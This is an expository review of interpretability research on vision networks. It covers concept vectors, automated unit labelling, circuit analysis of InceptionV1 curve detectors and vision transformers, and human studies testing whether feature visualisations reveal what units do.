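Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, started with a concept and looked for a matching direction in the network's activations. To study stripes, a user runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

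The next step is to measure how much the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activations for a photograph x move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h computes the zebra score from them. In a layer with two units, if the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so adding stripes would raise the score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If that holds for 90 zebra photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9.

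Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and kept a concept only if its scores consistently differed from 0.5. In InceptionV1 and a successor, they confirmed that stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and huskies for "dogsled".

Unlike a heatmap, the TCAV score describes how a named concept affects a whole class. But the user has to think of the concept first, and the vector also reflects anything else the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. The score also doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on the classification of every zebra photograph gets a perfect score.

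TCAV is still a standard reference for concept-based explanations. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) cites it as such, but instead explains the identification of a bee using rules that experts wrote about features such as dense hair on the hind legs. The paper states that the chosen rule doesn't reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

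### Labels in free text

*Network Dissection* can only choose labels from its list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit. Its training data came from people who described 20,000 units in seven networks, with three descriptions per unit. For a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, marks the active regions E, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

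log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The first term favours descriptions people would probably give for these regions, and the second favours descriptions they would rarely give for other units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. "Animals" then scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.14, so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

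On networks it hadn't trained on, MILAN scored 0.31–0.38 for agreement with human descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match, and *Network Dissection* scored 0.21–0.25. MILAN's mistakes included calling brass instruments noodle dishes and leaving out cupcakes when describing a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. *DeViL* (2023), a later system, scored 0.382 in its own comparison, against 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for an ordinary image-captioning method. These scores measure how closely a program's description matches what people write after looking at the same 15 images, and those people could also be wrong about the unit.

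*CoSy* (2024) points out that the need for human descriptions limits MILAN's use on other tasks. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2022, avoids this by using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The method picks the word whose scores over many pictures best match the unit's activations. MAIA, from a group at MIT in 2024, uses a language model that proposes a label, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises it if the unit doesn't respond as predicted. *CoSy* also tests finished labels, by generating pictures from a label's text and checking whether they activate the unit more than other pictures do.

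People's descriptions also need checking. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe sparse autoencoder features, rather than single units, from six vision transformers. They scored each description on how well it matched the nine pictures that activated the feature most, as measured by CLIP, and on how well it agreed with other people's descriptions. The first score leaves out pictures that activate the feature more weakly. Features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, got the most confident descriptions but the lowest agreement.

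## How did pictures of units become descriptions of circuits?

A correct label for a unit doesn't explain how the network computes the unit's activation or how later layers use it. Between 2018 and 2021, Chris Olah and his colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, moved from illustrating units to explaining how the weights produce the units' activations.

### Attribution with pictures as labels

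In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined feature visualisation with attribution. A user can pick a position in a photograph of a Labrador retriever and see which InceptionV1 units are most active there. Each unit is shown as its synthetic image instead of an index number. The researchers preferred images to words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them.

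The researchers then estimated how much a unit with activation a contributed to a class score S:

contribution = a × ∂S/∂a.

Suppose a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4, and the gradient is 0.5 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.25 for "tiger cat". The unit adds about 2 to the first score and subtracts about 1 from the second. Unlike a heatmap, this shows which detected patterns mattered. The calculation also works between hidden layers, so the user can find which earlier units led to the floppy-ear detection. The estimate is most reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear.

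A layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, which is too much for anyone to look through. The researchers therefore arranged each layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

A ≈ PQ.

Each column of P shows where a group of channels is active, and the matching row of Q shows which channels belong to it. If the channels for fur and snouts always increase and decrease together across a photograph, one group can represent both. The groups apply only to that photograph, so the user needs new groups for each one.

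### A map of a million activations

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extended this from one photograph to a million from ImageNet. The researchers ran each photograph through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position. A program then placed these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average.

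An average v is a combination of many units, so the image has to activate them in the right proportions. The researchers maximised

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ,

where h is the image's own list of activations, cos is the cosine similarity, and n sets how much the proportions count. For v = (1, 1), an image with activations (8, 0) has a larger dot product than one with (3, 3), 8 against 6. With n = 1 the scores are 5.7 and 6, so the image with the right proportions wins.

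In a middle layer, the map has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, bare ground, water, text, people and fruit. Each cell also has a label for the class it most supports. The user can single out the cells that support one class, and for "fireboat" these show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water helps to tell the two apart. The researchers also used the atlas to find a weakness in the network. Adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could change the network's answer to "great white shark".

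The atlas leaves out anything that does not occur in the sampled photographs. Averaging can also produce combinations that never occur. If half the activations in a cell are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), the image represents (5, 5), which no photograph produced.

In *Introducing Activation Atlases*, Olah and Schubert wrote that the results made them more optimistic about interpreting vision models "in a strong sense". But the atlas still didn't explain how the network computes any of the patterns it shows.

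### Three claims

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. The weights are the program's instructions, and nobody can follow them without knowing what the variables stand for. First-layer weights are readable because their inputs are colours. For later layers, Olah proposed using feature visualisations as the missing names. A weight between two units then has a meaning, such as "a wheel here is evidence for a car".

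Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims on which this programme rests:

- **Features:** networks consist of features that people can understand. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, and often simply a single unit.
- **Circuits:** the weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- **Universality:** similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

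"Zoom In" called all three of its claims speculative. To support the first, that units detect understandable features, it cited thousands of hours spent studying units and gave three examples from InceptionV1: curve detectors, a dog-head detector, and units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. To support the second, that connected features form understandable circuits, it showed how circuits build such units from earlier ones.

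The evidence for universality was much weaker, and Olah and colleagues described it as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and the fine-detail units in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a residual network, and a few such low-level features in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. This suggests that some simple features are common, but not that networks compute them in the same way. To show that they do, researchers would have to find matching weights between matching features in several networks.

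### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough study concerned ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. *Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that these units really detect curves:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images that maximise the activation | They show curves, even when the search rewards variety |
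| Photographs | The strongest activations come from curves at the expected angle, and weaker ones from imperfect curves |
| Drawn curves | Each unit responds near its preferred angle, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's activation falls, that of the next unit in the family rises |
| Incoming weights | They combine earlier line and curve detectors in the shape of a curve |
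| Outgoing weights | They lead to detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Hand-written weights | Artificial units behave much like the real ones |

Each kind of evidence makes up for a limitation of another. A synthetic image shows that curves activate a unit, but not what else activates it. Photographs show how the unit behaves in practice, but a curve might appear in them only by coincidence. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed clocks, but it also responded to drawn curves, so it was not a clock detector.

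In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined this unit, number 379, most closely. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and pictures with no curve. Nearly all the pictures that activated the unit strongly were curves. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the weak cases were not labelled as curves.

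To judge whether the weak cases matter, the researchers weighted each one by its activation. If a unit outputs 1 on 90 pictures and 50 on two others, those two account for 100/190, or 53%, of its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers put the rest down to noisy pictures and labelling errors, since attribution often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it has to account for a large share of the output, 45%. They gave no figure for the share of all curves that the unit detects, because labelling errors would have dominated it.

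The drawn curves gave clearer results, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. They also showed that the unit is fragile, since changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes altered its activation by several standard deviations.

### Reading a curve from the weights

InceptionV1 builds these units in stages. Its first layers detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and small curves, and mixed3b combines those into larger curves. In this part of the network, the weights connecting one channel to another form a 5 by 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position.

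A simplified arch detector shows how such weights work. It takes input from line detectors at three neighbouring positions, where the arch should rise, run flat and fall. At each position, it gives a weight of +1 to the line detector with the right slope and −1 to those with other slopes.

| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | rising, +1 | flat, +1 | falling, +1 | 3 | 3 |
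| Straight horizontal line | flat, −1 | flat, +1 | flat, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | falling, −1 | flat, +1 | rising, −1 | −1 | 0 |

Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement in the real weights. The positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation trace a curve on the 5 by 5 grid. The weights along the curve are negative when the two detectors have opposite orientations. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the later detector, so someone who understands one member of the family largely understands the others. Olah and colleagues simplified the published grids by multiplying two successive sets of weights together and ignoring a ReLU between them.

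A tidy pattern in the weights could still be a small part of what a unit does, especially as nobody has explained many of the smaller weights. To check their account of the algorithm, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, wrote a short Python program that used it to set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, without copying InceptionV1's weights. On drawn curves, the artificial units approximated InceptionV1's over a range of radii and orientations.

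This is strong evidence for the account, because a description that left out something essential would have produced units that didn't work. The artificial units are not a complete replacement, though, because they handled varied colours and textures less well than the original circuit.

Deeper in the network, *Zoom In* describes a circuit for dog heads. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, though it could have detected a dog from any arrangement of eyes, fur and snout. The units for each direction have negative weights to those for the other. A later unit has positive weights from both, so it responds to a head facing either way. The researchers tested part of this circuit by removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks, and Olah reported that the network then misclassified animals facing right.

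### How much of the network this explained

The group announced in the online journal Distill that it planned to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units one by one. In his 2020 talk, Olah said the group understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers, but added that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network". The standard for "quite well" was much lower than the one for curves. Some units had received only a few minutes' attention, and the ten curve detectors that went through all seven tests make up about 0.1% of the network's units.

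Studying the curve detectors had also taken months, although the researchers had expected it to take a week. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that this looks discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a whole network, but argues that a family's basic function is usually clear at a glance from synthetic images and photographs, and that the months were spent on finer detail. However, those images provide only the first two of the seven kinds of evidence, and they don't explain how the network computes the unit.

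### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a name

The units in InceptionV1 respond to how things look. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, neuroscientists had reported in 2005 that a nerve cell in the human brain responded to something more abstract. It responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other famous actors.

Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described similar units in CLIP, the model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The version he and his OpenAI colleagues studied processes pictures with a convolutional network, and they used feature visualisation and collections of pictures to study its units. Their best-known example is unit 244 in the next-to-last layer:

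| Stimulus | Nerve cell (Halle Berry) | CLIP unit 244 (Spider-Man) | InceptionV1 unit 483 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Responds | Responds, also to spiders | Responds to faces |
| Drawings | Responds | Responds, also to spider icons | No significant response |
| Written name | Responds | Responds to "spider" | Not a detector of any name |

Fortune (2021) reported that another unit responded to the colour yellow, to the word "yellow", and to the words "banana" and "lemon". The obvious explanation is the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet labels learn to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object, while CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a caption may mention Spider-Man whether the picture is a photograph, a comic or a page of text. Because CLIP responds to writing, a written label in a picture can lead it to name the label instead of the object.

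Goh told Fortune that networks may be "not as incomprehensible as we might think". The units support the first claim in *Zoom In*, because they stand for ideas that people can name, in a network trained on a different task. They are weaker evidence for the second, because describing what unit 244 responds to doesn't explain how earlier layers bring a face mask and a written word together. The group also didn't find a unit for everything CLIP can recognise. For example, CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, but they found no San Francisco unit.

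### Did the researchers choose the easy circuits?

People would guess that a vision system detects curves, and animals' brains detect them too. *Curve Detectors* gives convenience as one reason for studying these units, since curves are simple to draw and the units are only a few layers from the pixels. A sceptic could accept the account of curves and still doubt that the rest of the network is as orderly. Olah and colleagues had themselves found units that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

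*High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses this objection by studying units that nobody had expected, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The researchers found 15 of them in the layer mixed3a while going through the early layers systematically, and concluded that they help to detect the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The methods that had explained the curve detectors also worked on these units. This shows that researchers can understand features they didn't predict, but these units too are close to the pixels and have a simple geometric description.

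The ten units in the curve family leave gaps in the range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* explained these gaps partly by other units that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for combinations of units, and found more curve detectors that no single unit had revealed. It also found that some seemingly uninterpretable units contribute to features people can understand. This supports the claim that features are understandable directions, but it also means that researchers who looked only at single units had missed part of the circuit they knew best.

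A more general approach is to let a program choose the circuit. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) starts from any feature f(x) in a convolutional network and removes connections, leaving a sparse circuit whose output stays close to f(x). *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* did something similar for whole categories. The overlap between two categories' circuits ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%, depending on the pair.

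### Circuits in vision transformers

By then the *Zoom In* group had started studying language models, and other researchers had developed ways to search automatically for circuits in transformers, the type of network those models use. Vision transformers have the same basic design, so these methods could be adapted to them.

Besides its list of activations for each patch, a vision transformer usually keeps an extra one that collects the information for the final answer. Each layer updates the lists in two ways. Its *attention heads* move information between patches. For each patch i, a head computes a query q_i and compares it with a key k_j from every patch j. The share of information that it takes from patch j is

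exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d), summed over all patches m,

where d is the length of the query. The layer's other part, a small network called an MLP, processes each patch separately.

Heads and MLPs don't replace the lists but add to them:

new list = old list + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP.

Each component therefore receives the sum of everything that earlier components have added, so a connection, or *edge*, is naturally defined as one component's contribution to the input of a later one. A circuit is a set of these edges.

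*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a search for image classifiers. To find the circuit for "zebra", its method, Vi-CD, needs pairs of pictures. One is an ordinary photograph of a zebra, and in the other a program has replaced the zebra with plausible background. Vi-CD runs both through the network, then tries cutting one edge at a time by replacing the edge's contribution with its contribution from the picture without the zebra. If the zebra score hardly changes, the edge stays cut.

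For example, suppose a component receives contributions of 4, 1 and −2 from three earlier ones when the zebra is present, and 0.5, 1 and −1 when it is absent. (Real contributions are lists of numbers.) With the zebra present, the component's input is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. Cutting the first edge replaces the 4 with 0.5, which lowers the input to −0.5. The second edge carries 1 in both cases, so the search can remove it without changing the input.

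To keep the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues treated all the attention heads in a layer as sharing one input. Under this scheme, ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, has roughly 2,000 edges.

They called a circuit E_C faithful if restricting the network to it costs little performance:

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε,

where M is the accuracy on photographs of the class, E is the full set of edges and ε is the permitted loss. Accuracy is a different measure from the class score that guides the search, so the method isn't simply graded on what it optimised. On ViT-B, the circuits had nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best rival method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD is slower, because it has to test every edge at least once. The researchers describe results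 for every ImageNet class, although their list of search settings covers only 20.

These figures are less conclusive than they look because the test uses only photographs of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score. As evidence that the circuits don't do this, Żukowska and colleagues report that the combined circuits of two classes can distinguish those classes. The edges outside the circuit also still carry activations from the picture's background. The researchers consider this an advantage, because the circuit then describes how the network processes the object. But if a network recognises boats partly by the water, the circuit will omit the water's part in the decision.

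The circuits for one class also vary with the photographs used to find them. Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 200 edges each, with 160 in common, score 160/240, or 0.67. Circuits for the same class typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, overlapped more than unrelated ones. The researchers think the network contains several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, so looking for a single correct circuit may be a mistake.

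Because Vi-CD needs only pairs of pictures, researchers don't have to pick a circuit that looks easy to understand. It shows which components pass information to which others, but not what that information is. Żukowska and colleagues suggest studying the units within each edge next. Researchers could describe the curve detectors' algorithm well enough to write it themselves, but a list of 200 edges is not enough to do the same for recognising a zebra.

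## Do feature visualisations tell people what a unit does?

Olah and colleagues used synthetic images to label units when interpreting circuits, so a misleading image could lead them to misinterpret a circuit. Yet researchers had mostly judged such images by eye. If an image shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new picture. A group in Tübingen, Germany, began testing this in 2020.

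### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a channel of InceptionV1 more strongly. One was among the photographs that activated the channel most, and the other was among those that activated it least. In two of the three conditions, participants also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* in one condition and photographs in the other. The third condition had no reference images.

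The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also answered nearly four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

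A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number and kind of reference images:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One, strongly activating | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |

Photographs scored higher than synthetic images in all four arrangements tested. The last row repeats the first experiment's arrangement, but synthetic images scored ten points lower this time, so 82% is probably optimistic.

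Experts did no better than lay people. Channels the researchers had picked for their clear images were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defended this choice, arguing that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural pictures. A more serious limit, which they acknowledged, is that they made the task as easy as possible by testing only the extremes of each channel's activation.

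### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

*Feature Visualization* claimed that an advantage of synthetic images is that they separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to.

The same group (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues) tested this claim in 2021 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy with visible eyes.

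The study recruited 323 online workers, and the main comparison used 50 in each of five conditions. Two of the researchers also did the task.

| Reference images | Online workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

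Reference images helped people a little, but the kind of image made no significant difference. Simple rules that ignored the reference images did almost as well. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area.

Even the task's designers scored no higher than 73%, so it was hard for reasons that had little to do with the type of image. For some units, none of the reference images showed a clear pattern, and in some trials the two squares had similar effects on the activation. Scores were higher when the effects differed more. With such a narrow range of scores, the study could have missed a small advantage for synthetic images, but it found no sign of the clear advantage we would expect if they isolated causes and photographs didn't.

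### Nine networks compared

Both studies used InceptionV1, which researchers had favoured partly because its units seemed unusually meaningful. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since with more units, fewer of them should have to represent several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using the two-photograph task on nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a later convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million.

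The researchers chose 767 units at random, and about 30 people judged each one. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people scored roughly 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. Networks that were more accurate, or whose classifications agreed more closely with people's, weren't easier to interpret either.

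Photographs were also more helpful than synthetic images for all nine networks. One was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a network. Researchers had hoped that such networks would give clearer synthetic images. People did score higher with this network's synthetic images than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but they still scored far higher with photographs.

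Zimmermann and colleagues got the most damaging result when they ran a harder version of the task on ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of that network. They kept the same reference images but replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, choosing the strongly activating picture from around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images.

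A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of other photographs do. People therefore learned about only a tiny fraction of the unit's behaviour from the synthetic images. The harder test would be unfair if the less extreme photographs activated the unit for some unrelated reason. Separate peaks in the distribution of activations might have indicated this, but the researchers found a single smooth peak.

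### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's 2024 paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people.

Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two test photographs, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of reference images. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

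p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. For example, suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The bracket is 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35. This is positive, so the program prefers the right photograph. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

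These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores for individual units. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect measure could have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed its predictions. The program also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. On average, networks that were better at classifying pictures got lower scores.

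The close match with people's scores also shows that the task can be done without a description of what a unit does, since the program only compares how pictures look. A unit can get a high score just because its top photographs resemble each other and differ from its bottom ones. That is some evidence that the unit is interpretable, but a person could pass the test without being able to describe the unit correctly.

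### Images unrelated to a unit's behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether synthetic images can be trusted at all. They first altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but its synthetic image showed a doughnut.

The alteration combines two existing units, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, with a small added classifier E. The researchers trained E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that activation maximisation produces, including the unfinished ones. This is easy because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. The new unit A is then

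A = B + C, where B = max(0, D − kE) and C = max(0, F + kE − k),

and k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100. On a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, B is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A copies the feather unit. During activation maximisation E is 0, so B equals D and C is max(0, F − 100) = 0. The search therefore produces an image for the doughnut unit.

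Geirhos and colleagues used this trick to shuffle the synthetic images across the whole last layer. In another version, they made a unit's image show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally misclassified a photograph as a synthetic image.

Their other alteration, which needs no classifier, relies on activation maximisation usually pushing a unit far beyond the activation that any photograph produces. The researchers added units that stay at zero on photographs and switch on only at these extreme levels, where they redirect the search. Activation maximisation then produced nearly identical images for all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

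Geirhos and colleagues accept that their constructions assume bad intent and present them as a proof of concept. Feature visualisation can therefore be defended on the grounds that nobody builds ordinary networks this way. The constructions matter directly if, say, a regulator uses feature visualisation to inspect a network supplied by a company with something to hide. For ordinary networks, the argument against synthetic images depends on the paper's other evidence.

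### A check on an ordinary network

If a synthetic image for "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered InceptionV1, using ten synthetic images for each of ten classes. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that the typical similarity between two photographs was 1 if they belonged to the same class and 0 if they belonged to different classes.

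In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0. The activations for a synthetic cat were no closer to those for a photograph of a cat than to those for a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

A reviewer suggested that this might happen with any unusual picture. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other photograph collections, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class from these collections still resembled each other much more than the synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers, so ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

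The paper concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but a test of ten output units in one network is too limited to support that conclusion. A synthetic image might exaggerate colours and repeat textures, and so activate the early layers in unusual ways, while still showing a pattern that the unit responds to in photographs. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from a synthetic image which earlier units a photograph would activate, and to check synthetic images against other evidence, as the curve-detector study did.

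### What the maximum leaves open

The paper's theorem concerns how much anyone can learn about a function from its highest and lowest points. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for picture x. An ideal feature visualisation gives the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, x_max and x_min, and those activations, f_max and f_min. A user then makes a prediction g(x) of the activation for each other picture x. Without further information, the user can guess the midpoint of f_min and f_max every time and never be wrong by more than half the range.

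Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any way of turning the visualisation into predictions, there is another unit f′ with the same visualisation for which

max over x |f′(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

For example, two units could each take a single input between 0 and 1. Both have an activation of 0 when the input is 0, and 1 when the input is 1.

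- Unit P stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1.
- Unit Q rises steadily to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5, then stays there.

A user who knows only the end points can't tell P from Q. At an input of 0.5 their activations are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user can't even tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

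The theorem covers neural networks in general, and even functions that only rise or only fall. Reliable prediction is possible for a constant function or a straight line in one variable, but these are far simpler than any unit of interest.

This result and the 82% that people scored with synthetic images can both be true, because the result describes the worst case, like the theorem about attribution by Bilodeau and colleagues. In practice, most units may behave roughly as people expect, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to tell in advance which ones do. Their argument also applies to a short list of top photographs, which doesn't determine how the unit responds to other images either. The reason to prefer photographs is therefore that people do better with them, since neither kind of image is guaranteed to show what a unit does.

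The researchers also looked at whether simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction over the first few steps of activation maximisation. People did somewhat better on units where it changed less (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole search, showed no relation to how well people did, and the researchers treat the first result as preliminary. For now, they recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

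### A flaw in the two-photograph task

Colin and colleagues found that people could do the two-photograph task partly by elimination. If the weakly activating reference images mostly show maize, and one of the test photographs does too, a participant can rule that photograph out without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure the effect, they reran the task on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These should reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have scored 50%, the chance level. They scored significantly higher on both models, with 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials).

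| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |

ResNet-50 was easier to interpret on the original scores, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when these baselines are subtracted. That reversal is not secure, because simple subtraction ignores how much each network could gain. ResNet-50 could gain only 40 points above its baseline, against 46.4 for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 gained 57.5% of its available points and ViT-B/32 gained 56.9%, which is practically a tie. It is safer to conclude that small differences between networks in the 2023 study mean little.

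The flaw also affects the automated score, because a program scores higher if it recognises that a photograph resembles the weakly activating images. The finding that photographs help more than synthetic images is less affected, because in 2020 photographs also helped more in the setups without any weakly activating images, where this kind of elimination was impossible.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

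Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that can't be solved this way, and used them to compare six vision transformers. Two were *supervised*, meaning they had learned from class labels. The other four were *foundation models*, trained on broad collections of pictures for reuse in many tasks. They were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

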